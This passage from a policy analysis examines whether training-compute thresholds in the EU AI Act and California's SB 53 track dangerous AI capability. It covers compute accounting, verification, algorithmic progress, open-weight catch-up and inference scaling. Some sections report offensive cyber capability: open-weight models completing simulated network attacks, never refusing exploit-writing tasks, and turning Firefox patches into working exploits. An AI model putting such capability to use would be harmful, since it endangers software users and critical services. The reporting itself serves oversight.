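Erben and colleagues would leave most synthetic data out of the count, though they accept that the recital suggests including it. They would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's state at that moment. Most synthetic data fails this test because a developer can store it and use it to train other models, much like text that people wrote. The compute used to generate it is also hard to count. A developer may generate a hundred answers and keep only the best one, and an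 auditor who looks at the finished data set can't tell how many there were or which model wrote them. Erben and colleagues would also leave out abandoned runs, which they regard as contributing to the field's general progress and not to a particular model. I think the recital's wording, "intended to enhance", could cover an abandoned run or exclude it.

 The text doesn't settle it.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar difficulty, because a model has to generate many attempts before the developer can learn anything from them. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained through self-play in 2017, is an extreme case. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on the resulting position took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would give a total about 540 times too small. Erben and colleagues would include the search, since the positions were useful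 only to that program at that stage of its learning. SB 53 names reinforcement learning without saying whether the attempts count, but its natural meaning includes them, since the method doesn't work without them. The question has become more important as this kind of training has grown. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training had been rising about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than compute for pre-training.

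### Checking a declared number

A regulator who doubts a provider's figure can compare the two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. A small gap proves little, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but a tenfold tolerance is as large as the difference between the European and American thresholds. The regulator could make a third estimate from the energy used in training, which the AI Act requires providers to document. However, all of these figures come from the provider, and a provider that understated them consistently would pass these checks.

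Cloud companies' billing records don't depend on the provider's word, but they give only an upper limit on the run's size. A developer could avoid this check by dividing a run among several cloud companies, and some developers own their data centres. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would also need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records that support their declarations.

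Finding a training run that nobody declared is harder. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must under money-laundering rules. Biden's executive order called for something similar for foreign customers training highly capable models. Officials could also map large computing clusters from company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and electricity use, but this would only show who had enough computing power to train a covered model. Employees may know about undeclared runs, so Erben and colleagues want protected channels for whistleblowers. Chips that log their own activity would be more reliable, but the technology didn't exist when Erben and colleagues wrote. They doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements.

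They also propose that the regulator investigate any model that does unusually well on benchmarks for its declared compute. This assumes that developers get similar results from similar amounts of compute, so a company with better training methods would look the same as one that had lied about its total.

### Which models are over the lines

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that it thinks fell below that line but can't rule out. The list includes models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. It also includes Mistral Large, at about 1.1 × 10^25, whose French developer Clark expected the EU to regulate. The newest entries date from around mid-2025. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models over the EU's lower threshold of 10^23.

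Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. Where a company has published too little for either formula, Epoch usually infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. On models whose compute is known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. It overestimated DeepSeek-V2 by more than a factor of four. Some entries also depend on judgment calls. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4, but Epoch lists the model at 10^25 because it outperforms an earlier Inflection model that used that much.

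Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26. Epoch puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, with high precision. It puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model could be on either side of the line. In a later summary, Epoch lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

These numbers allow a partial test of the forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Kumar and Manning projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assigned 40% of it to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

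| Threshold | Forecast for end of 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Identified by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 33 by about mid-2025 |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 3, one of them doubtful |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | None |

The forecast for 10^25 looks reasonable, since Epoch's count reached the bottom of the end-2025 interval months before the year ended. The forecast for 10^26 looks too high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly predicted about 30 models by the start of 2027, but it extrapolated from the same database, so the agreement is little extra evidence. A model's absence from the count doesn't prove that it is small, though, because companies rarely publish their total training compute.

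One plausible reason both forecasts overshot is that they assumed companies would keep training larger models as they acquired more compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it once experiments are included. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also describes companies putting large amounts of compute into experiments to find better training recipes. Neither threshold covers most of that compute. If Epoch's low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 was also below the American threshold.

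### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, some considerably less, and that these include models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. SB 53's duties therefore do not apply to those models.

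McCandlish concluded that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than outsiders expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI does more of the research on algorithms, McCandlish argued, capabilities may improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish said that compute still matters, but that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. A 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, McCandlish said, and Anthropic now favours 10^25. That would probably cover more of Anthropic's models than of its competitors', since the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it cannot see their figures. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue important enough to justify it.

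The disclosure goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, which is a reason to believe it, but it gives few details. McCandlish gave no total for any model and didn't name the models below 10^26. McCandlish's only clarification of the counting method, passed on by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, was that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Whether it includes synthetic data or abandoned runs is unknown, and the imaginary model above shows that this could matter for a total near the threshold. "Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates training runs from public clues, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26.

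Nesov had previously put the Claude Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26, and the revision shows how outside estimates work. The old guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens:

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

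Nesov modestly changed two assumptions about numbers that only Anthropic knows. This reduced the estimated total by a factor of four and moved the models below the American threshold. Nesov chose the new numbers to fit McCandlish's statement, so they don't confirm it.

Other outside estimates for leading models were also in the hundreds of septillions. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had 10 to 25 times the compute of GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 using Epoch's figure for GPT-4. Estimates above 10^27, such as Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 for a run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, are for future models. Anthropic seems to have expected larger models sooner. It told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger.

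How much outsiders can tell therefore depends on the developer and the threshold. When a company publishes its parameter and token counts, as DeepSeek did, anyone can do the calculation. Most leading closed models are probably above 10^25, because Epoch puts their predecessors there and McCandlish expects a 10^25 threshold to cover more Claude models. Outsiders can say with some confidence that Grok-3 and Grok 4 are above 10^26, but they can say this of few other models. The EU's AI Office can request a provider's compute total, but the transparency reports that SB 53 requires don't have to include one. For most closed models, the public has to rely on the company to say whether California's law applies.

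## How dangerous can a model trained below the line be?

Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds assumed that neither better algorithms nor better post-training would let small models catch up quickly with the leading ones. On that assumption, a model below the threshold would resemble the leading models of some years earlier, and regulators would already know roughly what it could do. By 2026 the lag was only months. In June a Chinese company released a model, pre-trained with less than 10^25 operations, that was about as good at hacking as the best American models of four to seven months earlier.

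### How fast the required compute falls

Better training methods and data let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Researchers express this algorithmic progress through effective compute, which Anson Ho defines in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If new methods make training three times as efficient as it was last year, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations produces as able a model as a run of 1.2 × 10^26 would have last year. The smaller run's effective compute is above the American threshold, but the law counts only the operations performed.

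Policy papers usually assume that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold each year. An ability that needs 10^26 operations today would then need:

after one year: 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25

after two years: 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

It would fall below 10^25 about a month later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly calculates that a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024.

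The threefold figure comes from models of 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year on a weighted average. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. It calls this "catch-up" progress because it concerns abilities that some earlier model already had, which is the kind of progress that matters for a fixed threshold.

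Ho reviewed the published estimates in February 2026. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, the compute needed falls from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in one year instead of two. It takes nine months at MIRI's estimate of 20-fold a year, and 40 months at the low end of Ho's range.

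None of these rates is very reliable. Few companies publish their training compute, so some of the trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, and a line through those two points implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls 5^12-fold, or about 244 million-fold, a year. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given date, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could make its growth rate as much as nine times too fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly measured how much ability rose over time at a fixed compute budget, and found rises of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, depending on the budget.

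Ho also points out that a tenfold gain each year implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, and that their designs don't differ nearly that much. Better training data, including data that other models produced, probably explains a good part of the gain. Another part may come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. Ho reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper concludes that growth in compute, rather than the passing of time, may explain most of the measured progress.

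If that is right, the fall would slow once companies stopped enlarging their runs. That would do little to protect a fixed threshold in the meantime, because a developer that stops just short of 10^25 operations is already working at a scale where such methods help. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, so applying the result to any model that a law would cover is an extrapolation.

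A more recent review, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), reaches the lower rate from different evidence, the price of getting a fixed score from a model on tests of science, mathematics and programming. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, that price fell about threefold a year for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Threefold a year therefore looks like a cautious assumption, and the true rate is probably somewhat higher once post-training is included.

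Biden's order set the American threshold at 10^26 operations a little over three years ago. To keep covering models as capable as that much compute could produce then, the threshold would now have to be about 3 × 10^24 at the cautious threefold rate, just low enough to include DeepSeek-V3. At Ho's tenfold rate, it would have to be about 7 × 10^22, which is below the figure the EU uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

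*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about a proposed international limit on training, that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train dangerous models below it. Barnett adds that governing AI through compute would become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train such a model. But the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a regulator who wants to cover only the leading models has to keep raising the threshold. The Commission, which must keep the EU threshold up to date, therefore has a reason to lower it as algorithms improve and a reason to raise it as hardware gets cheaper.

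### How far behind the smaller models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart on it. Epoch AI lists scores next to its estimates of training compute, but the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Score | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
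| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | EU |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | EU and US states |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 | Neither |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | EU |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | Neither |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | Neither |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained with a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scores 22 points higher. Yet the EU presumes that GPT-4, but not Kimi K2.5, falls under its heaviest duties. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came out in the same month as Grok 4 and scores within two points of it on about a hundredth of the compute. Progress over time can't explain that gap in compute, so it must come from differences in the companies' methods and in what they chose to optimise. The scores have wide error margins, and benchmark results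 probably overstate the smaller models' abilities somewhat. Still, a hundredfold difference in compute is ten times the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds.

Most of the evidence on how long smaller models take to catch up is about open-weight models, since their developers publish more. The three models in this table that cross neither line are all open-weight, though an open-weight model isn't necessarily below a threshold. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private figure is probably closer to real use, because companies train towards public tests.

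Government testers have looked at one of these models closely. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It builds on the company's earlier GLM-5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, according to *GLM-5* (2026), and Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* reports 28.5 trillion tokens of pre-training data. The short formula then gives:

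6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24

That is about two-thirds of the EU threshold, before post-training.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran it on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert around 20 hours. It got about as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI estimated that a full run against the network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models.

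CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reached similar results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It rated the model level with Opus 4.6 on hacking and, overall, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. The model never refused on ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on real software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though CAISI didn't measure whether the answers were right. Anyone who downloads the parameters can remove the refusals that remain.

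Its successor GLM-5.3 came out in August, and by October researchers at Epoch AI had used it to attack Firefox. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and the researchers gave the model these fixes. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 apiece, each needing one click from the victim. A criminal could do the same with a downloaded copy, without anyone monitoring it. Epoch AI also reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

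### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly. She concluded that the thresholds governments had set would probably fail to reduce risk.

Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion. Cleaner data, better post-training and new designs can all make a model more capable for the same amount of compute. Hooker also objected that scaling laws predict only a model's loss, so nobody could say which dangerous ability would appear at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

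The index scores support Hooker's argument about size, but they don't show that compute is irrelevant. Scaling laws still hold among models that one company trains with the same recipe. The relation between compute and performance breaks down across companies and years, and a threshold law applies one cutoff to models across both.

Heim and Koessler treat the threshold as a first filter. This answers half of Hooker's objection, since later tests can clear a harmless model that crosses it. But those tests don't catch a dangerous model that stays below it, and Hooker's examples are of such models. A first filter can therefore raise many false alarms and still work, but it must miss few dangerous models.

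Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reached a similar conclusion from a different premise in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). He argued that pre-training was running short of good data, so companies would look for ability elsewhere and laws based on scale would no longer track them. The premise now looks doubtful, because the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster in 2026 than in earlier years. But companies have still looked for ability elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

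Caputo also expected the EU's compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because designation works only if the Commission knows which developers to watch, and that gets harder as more developers can build strong models.

### Do the largest runs still get there first?

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all of this and still argue that new abilities, which nobody has had time to prepare for, appear first in the most expensive models. Epoch AI expects this to continue. On that view, cheaper models that catch up later matter less, because regulators will already have had warning from the first model to reach the same ability.

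The evidence for this reply is strongest in hacking. AISI describes the jumps made by two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023, and it doesn't assume open-weight models will match them on the usual schedule. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57, GPT-5.5 at 41 and GLM-5.2 at 21. Outsiders believe Anthropic's Mythos models are very large. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3 × 10^27 operations for a leading 2026 model, probably Mythos 5. Similar guesses for the Opus models were perhaps four times too high, but a quarter of this figure would still be over the American threshold.

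Other recent models fit the reply badly. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 within a month with less than a seventh of its compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* said OpenAI did this by doing more post-training on a smaller model, and predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6. OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 had disappointed earlier that year. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI seemed to think GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. If McCandlish's account is right, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train.

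GLM-5.3 is a test of Heim and Koessler's doubt about post-training, because Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and changed only the post-training, using more compute and more varied tasks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* places the model more or less at the frontier of agentic coding, where a model completes programming jobs by itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, and it was six to seven months behind the closed models on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests. Better post-training therefore brought the model close to the leaders on some tasks, but not ahead of them in general.

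The extended post-training may have taken GLM-5.3 over the European threshold. Crossing it would have required another 3.2 × 10^24 operations, a little under half of the pre-training total. To cross the American threshold, Z.ai would have had to use almost 14 times as much compute for post-training as for pre-training.

The reply holds only as a claim about companies. The few that spend the most on computing overall, including experiments, still reach new abilities first, but the model that gets there may have had a fairly modest training run. A threshold of 10^25 operations would catch most such models, and one of 10^26 evidently misses some.

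Even where the largest run comes first, regulators gain only a few months. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Four to seven months is little time for a hospital or a water company to fix its software. After that, the model that criminals can download may well be one that no threshold covers.

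### Biological models

The models discussed so far are general ones, whose danger grows with their overall ability. Specialised models trained on protein or DNA sequences are different. Biologists use them to predict what a sequence does or to propose new ones, mostly for medicine and basic research. These models can't hold a conversation or write a program, so they would fail every benchmark in the Epoch index. Biosecurity experts worry that the same tools that help specialists design something useful might also help them design something harmful.

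These models are small compared with language models. EvolutionaryScale published the total for its own model. The other two totals are approximate because they come from the short formula.

| Model | Developer and year | Training data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM | BioMap and Tsinghua University, 2023 | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale, 2024 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 |
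| Evo 2 | Arc Institute and Nvidia, 2025 | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 |

All three took more than the 10^23 operations at which Biden's order required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences, but less than a quarter of the EU's 10^25. The order's drafters evidently saw that biological models needed a lower threshold than others. Even that threshold would have missed some important models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took only a few times 10^21 operations by most estimates.

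The laws now in force would exclude these models at any compute threshold, because those laws cover only general-purpose models. In the EU, the same condition means the Commission can't designate a DNA model of any size unless the model can also do a wide range of other tasks. The exclusion makes some sense, because lawmakers wrote these duties for companies with mass-market products, and many biological models come from universities and non-profits that could hardly meet them.

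For biological models, the choice of training data probably matters more to safety than the amount of compute. The Arc Institute left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data as a precaution. Another developer could include them and train a model with the same number of operations, and both models would fall on the same side of a compute threshold.

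## What does the count miss when a model gets more compute at run time?

A model usually does better on hard problems if it can compute for longer before it answers, even though its parameters stay the same. Researchers call the deliberate use of this effect inference scaling. The legal count includes only training compute, so a developer can train a model below the threshold, and whoever runs it can then make it more capable with compute that isn't counted.

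### How more computing improves an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the model answers immediately, a hard question gets hardly more computation than an easy one. The simplest remedy is to let the model write out its reasoning first, called a chain of thought. Every step adds computation, and the model uses its earlier steps as it writes the next, so it can split a problem into parts, find a mistake or drop an approach that isn't working.

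Another method is to have the model attempt the same problem many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and then select one answer. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one attempt in 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

Running a model many times helps only if somebody can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer can run each candidate program against a set of tests, and a hacker soon finds out whether an attack worked. Nobody can check an essay or a medical opinion that way. The usual substitute is to take the most common answer, which fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. The attempts also aren't independent, since a model that misinterprets a problem tends to do so every time.

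Search combines longer reasoning with multiple attempts. The model proposes several ways to begin, scores them, discards the weak ones and continues from the best until it has a full solution. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example. It was rated 3,055, the level of a professional Go player, when it picked moves straight from its network, and 5,185 when it searched ahead before each move. AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the world champion Lee Sedol, was rated 3,739. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gives these ratings in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

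Each further gain in accuracy takes more run-time compute than the last. Experimenters had observed that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derived the same pattern from a mathematical model of reasoning. Each doubling of compute then adds about the same number of points, but the tenth doubling takes 512 times as much additional compute as the first.

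### Reasoning training

Until late 2024, language models made poor use of extra time because they lost track of long arguments. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained to overcome this, using a method usually called reasoning training. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, lets it write out many attempts, and uses reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led to correct answers. The model gradually learns to plan, check its work and backtrack.

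Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably started from GPT-4o but had reasoning training and used more compute at run time. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training, and doubts that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed the scores noticeably. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could get 10% more compute for reasoning training and, at 9.9 × 10^24, still be just below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

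That comparison changes both the training and the length of the reasoning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord separates the two by plotting scores against the number of tokens a model used. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only somewhat better. Most of its improvement came from being able to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models took around 1% more training compute. The laws count that increase, but not the thirtyfold increase in tokens.

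Ord also estimates that a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. In OpenAI's charts, 100 times the inference compute raised o1's score on a high-school mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the estimate rests on a few points from one company's charts, and that better training algorithms have probably raised the returns to reinforcement learning since.

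Reasoning training now uses enough compute to show up in the legal count. According to a chart that xAI published in July 2025, reinforcement learning for Grok 4 took about as much compute as pre-training. If the two start out equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A company trying to improve on the leading models can no longer add a great deal of reasoning training with only 1% more training compute.

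### What larger budgets added in 2026

Newer models can make use of far more run-time compute than o1 could. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, measured this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than testers normally allow, and let them submit more than one answer per attempt.

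| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

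The gains in software are small because testers already allow millions of tokens there. HealthBench is a real exception, since every model levelled off within the small usual budget, probably because it had no way to check its own medical answers. The FrontierMath figure is an average over only 12 problems, and the models differed so much that the uncertainty is about as large as the gain.

In half of the attempts, the testers told the model whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Ordinary users can rarely give such feedback on exam questions, because they wouldn't need to ask if they already knew the answer. A hacker, however, gets it automatically by seeing whether an attack on the target computer works.

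Hacking is also where the extra compute matters most for regulation. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets. According to *More compute, more capability*, when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest hacking task that the leading models complete four times out of five grew from one that would take a skilled human about 2 hours to one that would take about 14. No model AISI tested finished its 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with less than 30 million tokens.

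These results also matter for models above the thresholds. A company required to test its model for dangerous abilities can report a reassuring score because it stopped the test early. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% with 50 million, which could be the difference between passing and failing a safety threshold.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

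Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 how much extra run-time compute it takes to replace training compute, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb. Each technique for trading one kind of compute for the other can usually cut one by about a factor of ten if the other increases by somewhat more than a factor of ten. For example, DeepMind's programming model AlphaCode could have reached the same performance with a tenth of the training compute if it had generated about 30 times as many attempts.

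According to Ord, ten times the inference compute improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, and his rule of thumb is 5 times. The table applies these rates to a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

| Training compute that 10 times the inference is worth | Equivalent with 100 times the inference | Equivalent with 10,000 times the inference |
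|---|---|---|
| 3 times | about 10^25 | about 10^26 |
| 5 times (Ord's rule) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 10 times | 10^26 | 10^28 |

By Ord's rule, this model passes the European threshold with 100 times the usual inference and the American one with 10,000 times. He rounds the figure for the second case up to 10^27.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checks Ord's rule against public test results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and the best models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The paper describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts differ only 14-fold, about half the 27-fold that Ord's rule implies. Inference therefore looks at least as good a substitute for training as Ord assumed. Smaller models also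 usually use fewer operations per token, which further reduces the compute needed.

The two disagree about how far run-time compute can replace training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, for every period from 2024 on, scores rise more and more slowly with extra tokens and then level off. Models with more training compute also score higher at any given number of tokens. If that holds generally, a model trained with 10^24 operations levels off well below the performance of one trained with 10^27. Villalobos and Atkinson likewise expected a combination of techniques to save no more than two or three orders of magnitude of training compute. By that estimate, the 10^28 in the table is out of reach and Ord's 10^27 is at the very edge.

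Small models also seem to gain least from extra run-time compute on the tasks where gains would matter most. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, which was released on the same day. On SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token. The smaller model gained more on an easier test of customer service.

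Ruiloba Portilla's data, though, cover only single runs, not repeated attempts with a selection step. Villalobos and Atkinson made an exception for tasks where answers are easy to check and failed attempts have no consequences. For these, they thought a user could productively use a million times more compute at run time, which would make up for 1,000 times less in training. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, but said hacking might. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations would again perform like one trained with 10^27, on the kind of task that worries regulators. Nobody appears to have tested the estimate near that scale.

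### Ord's argument about thresholds

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argued that the move to inference scaling could "derail" governance by training compute. A threshold is meant to separate the few potentially dangerous models from the many harmless ones, which works only if a model's danger is fixed when its training ends. A user who cares about a handful of tasks could give each of them 100,000 times the normal compute and get the performance of a much larger model. Ord suspected that OpenAI had already sold something like this with its research assistant, deep research, which may have outperformed a model pre-trained with 10^26 operations despite using less training compute.

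Regulators can't fix this by adding run-time operations to the total. Take GLM-5, with its 40 billion active parameters, and a hacking run of 50 million tokens, as long as AISI's longest runs on its short tasks:

2 × (40 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) = 4 × 10^18

That is less than a millionth of the 6.8 × 10^24 operations in the model's pre-training, so it would be lost in rounding. Ord himself objects that a total including inference would depend on what each user does with the model, whereas current thresholds apply to the model itself.

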